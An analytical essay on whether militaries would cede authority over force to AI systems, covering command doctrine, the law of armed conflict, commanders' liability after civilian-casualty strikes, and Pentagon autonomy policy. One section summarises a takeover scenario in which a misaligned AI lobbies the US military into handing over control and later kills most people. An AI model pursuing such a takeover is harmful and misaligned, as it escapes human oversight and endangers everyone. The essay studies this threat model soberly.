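# Why militaries resist ceding authority to AI, and whether that resistance would survive a major war

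## What ceding authority means, and the argument that militaries will refuse

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, plan strikes and steer weapons. Ceding authority means going further and letting an AI system decide on the use of force without a person deciding each case. People who study war want to know how fast militaries will take that step. Those who study the risk of AI escaping human control also worry that officers might give a system with harmful goals command of weapons.

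In some AI takeover scenarios, a military hands authority to AI systems. Sceptics argue that in a real military, law, slow procurement, service culture and officers' career interests would make the people in charge refuse, just as these factors delayed earlier kinds of automation. Whether the sceptics are right depends first on what authority the military would be giving up. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and other armed forces may behave differently.

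### Authority and responsibility

Militaries distinguish authority from responsibility. *Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's basic manual on the subject, defines authority as "the right and power to judge, act or command". A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate, who then decides and acts in the commander's name. The commander keeps overall responsibility for the mission, for the lives of the people under command and for what the force does or fails to do, even without any personal fault. The manual gives the example of a 2017 raid in Yemen in which American forces lost a serviceman and an aircraft and caused civilian casualties. The general who led US Central Command testified publicly that he was responsible.

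The U.S. Army applies the same rule in its command doctrine, ADP 6-0 (2019). Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, while commanders "remain solely responsible and accountable" for the resulting actions. Yet the doctrine strongly favours delegation. Subordinates must act on their own initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation or they lose contact with headquarters, provided they stay within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result.

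So an army that resists delegating to a machine is objecting to the recipient rather than to delegation itself. A sergeant has trained with the unit, can understand intentions that the orders don't spell out, and faces punishment for abusing the commander's trust. Software can't be punished, and a commander who relies on it has no subordinate to share the blame. The Australian manual adds that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform". A commander can still give a task to a machine, but must answer for the result and so has a reason to be careful.

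### Four things a machine may be given

"Putting AI in charge" can mean any of four quite different arrangements, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. A captain and three operators run an air-defence cell that protects a port with two batteries of interceptor missiles. They have just received an AI system.

At first the system only advises the captain. It combines the radar tracks, marks one as a probable cruise missile and recommends a shot, but nothing launches unless the captain acts.

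After some weeks, the captain lets the system execute the attack. The captain still chooses which track to destroy and gives the order, but the system chooses the launcher, when to fire, and the interceptor's path.

Then sixty drones approach at once, too many for anyone to target one by one. The captain authorizes the system to fire for thirty minutes at anything in a marked sector that flies below a set height and sends no signal identifying it as friendly. The system now chooses targets within the captain's limits on place, time and type, and the captain may learn what it chose only after it has fired. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies a system that can do this as an autonomous weapon system.

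Under standing authority, by contrast, the system would run every battery on the coast and the aircraft that hunt enemy launchers. It would write its own rules for what to engage, move its own launchers, and decide which towns go without cover when interceptors run short. It would keep this authority until someone with the rank and the means took it back.

Much of today's military AI is used for advice. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, AI tools helped synthesise intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Weapons that make choices within set bounds predate today's AI. CNAS's *Institutional Roadblocks to the Defense Department's Adoption of AI* (2020), by Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser, describes the US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s as the first operational fully autonomous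 weapon.

The takeover scenarios depend on AI having standing authority. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, made a similar distinction in an interview, the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). An autonomous aircraft on a mission that people assigned fights at machine speed, but under supervision. People get really worried, Horowitz said, at the thought of the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific handing a large war to an algorithm that picks the targets, the sensors and the shooters. But if the captain at the port renews a thirty-minute permission every thirty minutes for a month, the system comes close to having standing authority over the port's defences, even though nobody decided to grant it.

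Authority can be delegated formally, through an order, a rule or a piece of doctrine. It can also be delegated in practice, when a person still approves but the machine's recommendation in effect settles the outcome. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) calls this "rubber-stamping". The tempo of the Iran campaign shows why people worry about it. US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That averages one target about every three minutes. The rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, since many people can work in parallel, and US military leaders insist that humans still make the final decisions.

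### What a takeover scenario assumes

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races ahead with an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. That AI designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. Agent-5 soon advises cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises that within months it can supply weapons to resist them. The military then hands over control, as "top brass puts aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". China's AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

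The scenario assumes that key decision-makers think the AI is safe because it has done superbly on tests, and that they give it autonomy voluntarily. They are motivated by an arms race, but the two countries are not fighting each other. Agent-5 persuades them through ordinary lobbying, and the scenario's creators think the story would hold up even if it were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Much of the transfer of authority is informal, since Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations.

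A sceptic will notice that the scenario covers the armed forces' reluctance in a single clause about discomfort. But the scenario depends less on the generals than it first appears to. Agent-5 also gets factories in special economic zones where governments waive bureaucratic rules, and by the end of 2028 these produce a million robots a month. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. A firm refusal by the Pentagon would have slowed this down but might not have prevented it.

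The fear of falling behind is real. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems faster, the United States will enter future wars with shrinking windows of superiority. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, though the article offers no other evidence for this. The Nation (2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" institution. An order to adopt AI quickly falls far short of granting it standing authority. Still, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University commentary, Annett and Giordano see a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority" in the Pentagon's 2026 push.

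### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case for refusal runs as follows.

1. AI gains weapons through a military only if people grant it standing authority.
2. Law, procurement, culture and careers give those people reasons to refuse.
3. Earlier automation was slow for these reasons.
4. The reasons persist in war.

If all this is true, militaries will not give up standing authority, and a scenario that requires them to do so fails at that step.

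The claim that AI needs a grant of authority would be false if an AI could gain power through a military in any other way. It might break into weapons systems or persuade officers to give the orders it wants. It might also benefit from approvals that have become automatic, or from temporary permissions that never lapse. The sceptic can instead claim only that nobody will *formally* cede authority, which is easier to defend but rules out much less. The words "through a military" also exclude everything an AI could do with laboratories and factories.

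The reasons to refuse would matter little if the people who decide had stronger incentives to accept. An officer whose promotion depends on fielding AI quickly has a career reason to say yes, and a ruler may trust a machine more than the officer corps. Horowitz argues that autocracies gain from cutting unreliable people out of the chain of command, and notes that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system meant to make a nuclear launch possible even after an attack had killed the leadership. States that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike are similarly tempted. But Horowitz also points out that leaders of every kind like to keep control and a way out of a fight, and thinks this preference has mostly prevailed so far. The United States, Britain, France and China have all declared support for human control over nuclear weapons, though outsiders could hardly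 verify it.

The historical premise is a claim about why militaries adopted systems slowly, so a list of slow programmes will not establish it. If a system arrived late because it did not work, the delay was an engineering problem that better engineering would fix. If militaries had quickly accepted a machine that threatened powerful officers and raised obvious legal trouble, that would be strong evidence against the sceptic.

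The evidence on whether this resistance would survive a major war is whether militaries under severe pressure dropped their restraints, how far they went, and whether they restored them afterward. Letting machines choose targets within limits during an emergency would weaken the premise that militaries will refuse to cede authority, but only a grant of standing authority would refute it. Small wars are a poor guide because the stronger side can keep its restraints at little risk.

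Even if every premise of the argument is true, it does not follow that militaries will refuse. People with good reasons to refuse could still cede authority, because they weigh those reasons against the fear of defeat. A takeover may also need only one sufficiently powerful military to give way, so the sceptic has to show that all of them would refuse.

### Who holds views of this kind

The best-developed theory on the sceptic's side is Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Organisational change here means disruption to what the force regards as its main task, or to the status of its elites, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Among the cases described in the Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the book, nuclear weapons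 were very expensive but required little reorganisation. Suicide bombing required a great deal, which is how Horowitz explains why al-Qaeda adopted it and older groups such as the Provisional IRA never did.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses algorithms to analyse drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, never received production funding, which Horowitz blames on bureaucratic resistance. By this logic, standing authority for AI should be among the hardest things for a military to accept, because it displaces commanders.

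But the theory concerns how fast innovations spread and who adopts them. It does not predict that militaries will refuse for good, and one of its main examples shows that restraint in the leading military can pass the advantage to another. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first valued it for planes that could spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in the battleship, turned it into a mobile airfield and transformed naval war. The theory also has a measurement problem. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz had used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility, when size would have been a better guide. Without an agreed measure, any slow adoption can be attributed to "organisational resistance" after the fact. Horowitz concedes that arguments from military culture carry a similar risk.

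Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which society transforms will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. War looks like such a field, but it differs greatly from medicine because an enemy will try to exploit the delay. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat institutions as fixed, and regard finding a bottleneck as the start of working out how to widen it.

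Specialists on military adoption take the same attitude. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as an Army aviation officer to identify eight bottlenecks and recommends what the government should do about them. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that American forces adopt AI too slowly far more often than too quickly, and that it was time to "hit the accelerator" on uses that have proved effective. Neither recommends giving machines standing authority, but the writers who document these restraints most closely want many of them removed, and some of those writers have influence at the Pentagon.

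## Commanders' liability under the law of armed conflict

Sceptics name law first among the restraints. An officer who could go to prison for what a machine does has a strong reason to keep the decision in human hands. The strength of that reason depends on what the law holds officers responsible for and on what has happened to officers whose forces killed the wrong people.

### Duties in an attack

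The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the use of force in war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out its most detailed rules for attacks. Under the duty of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful under both duties. For example, shelling an ammunition depot may be legal even if the gunners expect to kill two people who live next door.

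Article 57 adds a duty of precaution for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander with ninety seconds to decide is required to check less than one with a week.

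The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* (2015, revised 2023) places these duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. It says the rules on attacks bind persons and "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves". A person's duty to take precautions may be greater when the weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. On this reading, a person must judge whether using a drone in a particular place and for a particular length of time is proportionate, but the drone doesn't have to be able to make that judgment itself. This leaves plenty of room for autonomous weapons, though someone is always accountable for activating them.

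The United States signed Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American forces. Distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions still bind them as customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Washington accepts the core of all three while disputing some details. Britain, Australia, Russia and China have joined the Protocol, but Israel has not.

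### Answering for subordinates

A commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Article 87 of the Protocol obliges states to make their commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by the forces under them. Under Article 86, a superior shares responsibility for a subordinate's breach if the superior knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

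The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a stricter test. Under its Article 28, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or "should have known", about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. A commander who never asked for reports may therefore be guilty under Article 28 even if a prosecutor cannot show that warning signs reached the commander, as Article 86 requires.

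The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but told the United Nations in 2002 that it did not intend to join. Command responsibility therefore applies to American officers through customary international law, which was shaped in good part by an American case. In 1946 the Supreme Court let stand a military commission's death sentence on General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians in Manila, though he argued that he had lost contact with many of his troops. Congress later wrote a "should have known" rule into the Military Commissions Act of 2009, which governs trials of foreign detainees. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American troops, has no equivalent article. To charge an American commander, military prosecutors must show that he or she took part in the crime or neglected a duty.

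International courts have not made up for this. In 2016 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, its first conviction under Article 28. Appeal judges overturned it two years later, partly because they thought the trial court had expected too much of a commander far from his troops. In 2024 the court issued warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, with charges that included failure to control subordinates, but none of the four has stood trial.

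### A bus in a ten-kilometre box

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would apply to an autonomous weapon. A battalion commander expects enemy armour to cross a valley overnight. The commander activates a group of loitering drones that recognise armoured vehicles, and limits them to an area ten kilometres square for six hours. In the fourth hour, a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and destroys it, killing twenty-two villagers, though no person chose the bus as a target.

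To convict the commander directly under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander intentionally attacked civilians or launched an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. This commander did neither. Even if the commander had known that a night bus crossed the valley, and tests had shown that the drones mistake one bus in ten for a troop carrier, a prosecutor at the ICC would still have to prove knowledge that civilian deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events. A one-in-ten chance probably falls short. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia might have convicted the same officer. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, it held in 2003 that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

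The duty to cancel an attack is difficult for a different reason, because a commander can stop a strike on a bus only by seeing the bus and contacting the drone in time. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the commander can do neither after launch and has to take every precaution beforehand, by checking the bus timetable, shrinking the box, shortening the six hours, or choosing another weapon. The longer the drones fly alone, the less reliable the commander's original checks become, because traffic changes and people move.

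Command responsibility does not make a commander liable for what a drone does, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a drone can't commit one. A drone has no intent, and no court can try it. The commander does have human subordinates, such as the technician who loaded the recognition software, but the technician's carelessness is not a war crime either. Some lawyers would like to treat the machine as a subordinate by analogy, but this would probably take a new law, because criminal courts are wary of stretching an offence to cover conduct its drafters did not have in mind.

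Dereliction of duty is a better fit. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The duty could come from the rules of engagement, a unit's own procedures or the manual for the drones. A commander who skipped a required check of civilian traffic could be convicted without proof of intent to harm anyone. But the maximum sentences run from a few months to a couple of years, and the military itself decides whether to prosecute. Most such cases end with a reprimand rather than a trial.

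The remaining option is to hold the state responsible. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations, and customary law is similar. Neither requires proof of a guilty mind. The villagers' families would still have to show a violation, and there may not have been one if the commander took every feasible precaution. They would also need a court that could hear their claim. States are generally immune from suit in each other's courts, US law shields the government from claims over combat activities, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In practice, the families could hope for a voluntary payment.

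So the careful commander in this example has very little to fear from the law, and the careless one is more likely to lose a career than go to prison. Legal liability gives both a reason to draw the box tightly and keep records, but not much reason to avoid using the drones.

Standing authority is a harder legal case. If an AI system defends a whole coast for months and picks its own targets, it is difficult to identify anyone who planned or decided upon a given attack, yet Article 57 places its duties on such a person. A military lawyer could reasonably advise that the arrangement is unlawful from the start. A government that wanted it badly enough would reply that the general who signed the order decided on every attack that followed. No treaty settles how many attacks, over what period, a single decision can cover.

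### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether cases like the bus leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm done by a machine for which no person meets the conditions of blame. Robert Sparrow made the classic case for such a gap in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each killing, because killing people without that accountability denies them the respect owed even to enemies. He then asks who could be answerable when a highly autonomous weapon commits an atrocity.

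It is hard to blame the programmers for what an autonomous weapon does. If they warned the military that the system might choose badly, the military accepted the risk, and a machine that learns will do things its makers could not predict. Blaming the commanding officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous, because its choices no longer follow from the officer's orders. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who has enough independence to escape adult control but too little to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

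A commander's responsibility depends largely on how autonomous the weapon is. The drones over the valley chose among vehicles within limits set by an officer, using software with a known error rate. Holding that officer responsible is no less reasonable than holding a gunner responsible for where shells tend to fall. Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines whose choices nobody can foresee, so it is a better objection to giving a machine standing authority than to allowing it thirty minutes of automatic fire.

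James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, denies that there is a gap. In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), he argues that commanders are directly accountable for the means they choose to fight with, including AI, and that military accountability has always extended beyond criminal law. For example, a navy may relieve a captain of command if their ship runs aground while they are asleep. Kraska's view fits the doctrine of undivided command responsibility in the American and Australian manuals. But it answers Sparrow only if the services actually hold commanders to account when machines go wrong.

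Rebecca Crootof accepts more of the problem. *War Torts* (2016) points out that an autonomous weapon could do something that would clearly be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, even if no one acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof would keep criminal law for people who did act that way and create a separate regime in which states pay for the harm, much as a company pays for damage from a dangerous but lawful activity. This would benefit victims and give governments a financial reason to buy reliable weapons. But individual officers would be no more cautious than before, because their own money and freedom would not be at stake.

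In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person may be blamed when automated systems fail. Elish examines accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which public accounts dwelt on the mistakes of human operators who had limited control over an automated system. Elish argues that these operators take the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

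Whether liability gives officers a reason to resist autonomous weapons depends on which position is right. If Sparrow is right that nobody could fairly take the blame, officers have less to fear from an autonomous weapon than from a rifle, and his argument for banning such weapons becomes a reason an officer might accept one. If Kraska is right, officers have strong reason to be cautious. If Elish is right, the person with most to fear is a junior operator, who has the least say in whether the military adopts the system.

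### What happened to commanders after four strikes

The four strikes below show how the US military dealt with the people in command after a mistake killed many civilians, though none of the strikes involved a weapon that chose its own target.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz about seven minutes after takeoff. All 290 people aboard died. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked and that its data showed the airliner climbing. Crew members under stress had reported it descending towards the ship like an attacking fighter. Superiors considered a letter of censure for one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it. The captain, Will Rogers, finished his tour in command and later received the Legion of Merit for it. In 1996 the United States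 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led their sensors to an open field, and they settled on the hospital because it roughly matched the description. Investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but court-martialled none of them.

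The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Drone operators had followed his car for hours, believing it carried a bomb. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' advice that nobody be punished.

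In the deadliest recent case, which is still open, American forces struck a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab while attacking a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157. Two sources told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

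What commanders knew is more troubling here than in the three earlier cases. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of its sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If they are right, people with authority over the strikes saw a warning and went ahead, which comes much closer to recklessness than anything known about Kabul. Amnesty International (2026) and Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argue that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime. A failure to take precautions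 would make the state responsible, while a war crime could expose individuals to prosecution.

Nobody has got that far. According to members of Congress who spoke to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, and the command has held on to it. On 19 May the command's chief said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In late September, CNN still described the investigation as stuck.

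Iran's government submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). A civil hearing had opened in Tehran by 30 November, the state broadcaster reported in *'They never came home'* (2026). Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court would need either Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council to refer the case, and the United States can veto a referral. The Pentagon had announced no punishment by late November.

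In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency found that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had done less damage than President Trump had claimed. Its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Cohen's sources say that senior leaders did not want a repeat, which helps to explain why nobody ordered the agency's usual in-depth review after Minab. A US official said instead that the independent investigation had replaced the review. Lower-ranking officers may well draw conclusions about which kinds of mistake endanger their careers.

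The four cases weaken the claim that fear of prosecution keeps commanders cautious. Three of the strikes led to no known punishment and one led to administrative penalties. These outcomes make legal sense, because investigators treated the killings they finished examining as mistakes, and the law reserves its heaviest penalties for people who mean harm. American courts-martial have convicted soldiers who murdered civilians deliberately, but a badly judged use of AI would mostly produce accidents.

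As Kunduz shows, discipline can still harm officers, because losing a command can end a career. An officer who has spent twenty years working towards command of a battalion may fear that more than a remote chance of trial. Australia went further in 2024, when its defence minister, Richard Marles, stripped medals from officers who had held command in Afghanistan while special forces soldiers allegedly murdered prisoners and civilians. No court had convicted those officers of any offence.

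### The machine as cover

Liability could even push officers towards AI. After a strike goes wrong, investigators ask whether the commander acted reasonably on the information available. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question for the Minab strike was whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

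If an officer follows a recommendation from a system with a good record and civilians die, the officer can point to an approved tool, its test results and everyone else's reliance on it. If another officer overrules the system and an enemy missile it had correctly identified kills forty soldiers, that officer has to defend a hunch. Where the software is widely trusted, following it becomes the safe choice for an officer's career, even if the law puts the same duty on both officers.

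Officially, commanders have no such excuse. Responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", a Pentagon official told Lyngaas. Software companies have reason to agree. American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System for targeting, but when Bloomberg investigated the Minab strike, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports this reply in a summary of Bloomberg's findings, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

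According to the same summary, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the site, but it didn't. An analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the compound had changed, but had logged this in a system not connected to the main targeting database. If this account is accurate, those staff assumed the software was doing a check for which its maker accepted no responsibility.

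Earlier reports pointed away from AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that humans were at fault. The accounts can be reconciled, because old data and the decision to ignore warnings would be human failures, but misplaced trust in software could have made them harder to catch. Until the Pentagon releases its report, outsiders can't say how much the software mattered.

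Either way, the blame is spread across many people. A US official told Cohen that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. When analysts, database managers, a contractor, planners and commanders each contributed something, each can truthfully deny sole responsibility for the deaths. AI adds another layer, which may protect senior officers while a junior operator who clicked "approve" takes the kind of blame that Elish describes. No court is known to have tested either outcome for an autonomous weapon.

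### Military lawyers

In the US military, commanders approve strikes, and uniformed lawyers called judge advocates advise them. Judge advocates work in headquarters and operations centres. Before a planned strike, a judge advocate reviews the evidence that the target is military, the estimate of civilian harm and the rules of engagement, then tells the commander whether there is a legal objection. A commander can go ahead over an objection, but will have trouble claiming afterwards to have acted in good faith. A lawyer's agreement helps protect the commander if something goes wrong. Protocol I requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders, and US law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independence of judge advocates' advice.

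This check takes time. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander asks over the radio whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, gets an answer, asks the allied intelligence cell one more question and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for six months.

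The article criticizes published Australian doctrine for having no standard for judging that decision. Command responsibility and the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all apply, yet the commander "neither built nor reviewed" the recommendation and can't fully audit it. The proposed remedies are modest. One is a script of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and ending with what the commander would ask given ten more seconds. Another would require a second officer to agree when the risk is above a set level. The writer, who claims to have been in such a room, closes by reminding officers that they can say no.

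A commander who needs that reminder is not a very reliable barrier to ceding authority to AI. Still, the scene supports part of the sceptical case. The officer felt personally answerable, looked for a lawyer and hesitated over a machine's advice, all without any realistic fear of trial. Professional conscience seems to have influenced the officer more than the threat of punishment did, although the hesitation ended in approval.

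Some judge advocates want to move the legal check earlier. Major Jason DiNapoli of the US Army argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in the loop", because the answer depends on where you draw the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but is only supervising if the process is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli would instead ask whether people have meaningful control over the whole system, from its design to its use. He also sees a regulatory gap in how the military uses AI to develop targets. For the commander with ninety seconds, most of the useful legal work would have to be done before the recommendation appeared.

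In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In his book *The War on Warriors* (2024), he recalls telling his platoon in Iraq to disregard a military lawyer's guidance on when they could shoot. In September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised more authority for troops in the field. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They are often stricter than the law requires, so a defence secretary can loosen them a long way without breaking any treaty.

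Hegseth also cut back the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Bloomberg, as summarised by Erfan, put the cut at about 90 per cent across the department, and from ten people to one at Central Command. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A lawyer can assess only the facts in the target file, so losing the people who check those facts weakens legal advice even when the lawyers stay independent.

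Hegseth maintains that the limits on AI are intact. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told a Senate committee during the Iran war, in Lyngaas's account. Everything he has changed is compatible with that statement, because the law of armed conflict does not specify how many lawyers must look at a target, how long they must have, or where in the process a commander may rely on software. The changes to the lawyers' leadership and the speech at Quantico came before the war with Iran began, so it was a new defence secretary, rather than a wartime emergency, who weakened this restraint.

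## Government rules on human judgment in weapons, and who can change them

Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions rests more on Pentagon policy than on any treaty. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

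The directive sets conditions for weapons that choose their own targets and names the officials who must approve them. News reports often describe it as a ban, but it does not prohibit these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said the same in 2023 in remarks that Breaking Defense reported.

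### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. For example, a homing missile that steers itself towards a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator chose that ship.

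A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drones over the valley attack any armoured vehicle they find, so they are autonomous weapons despite the commander's limits on place and time.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and time the shot, as long as an operator decides what to hit. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds has still formally selected each target. A military can therefore delegate much more to software in practice before a weapon counts as autonomous.

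The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. Targeting software that only recommends strikes would seem to be exempt because it isn't a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by classifying the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. The gap matters for takeover scenarios because an AI with standing authority would work more like a headquarters than a missile. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

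### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

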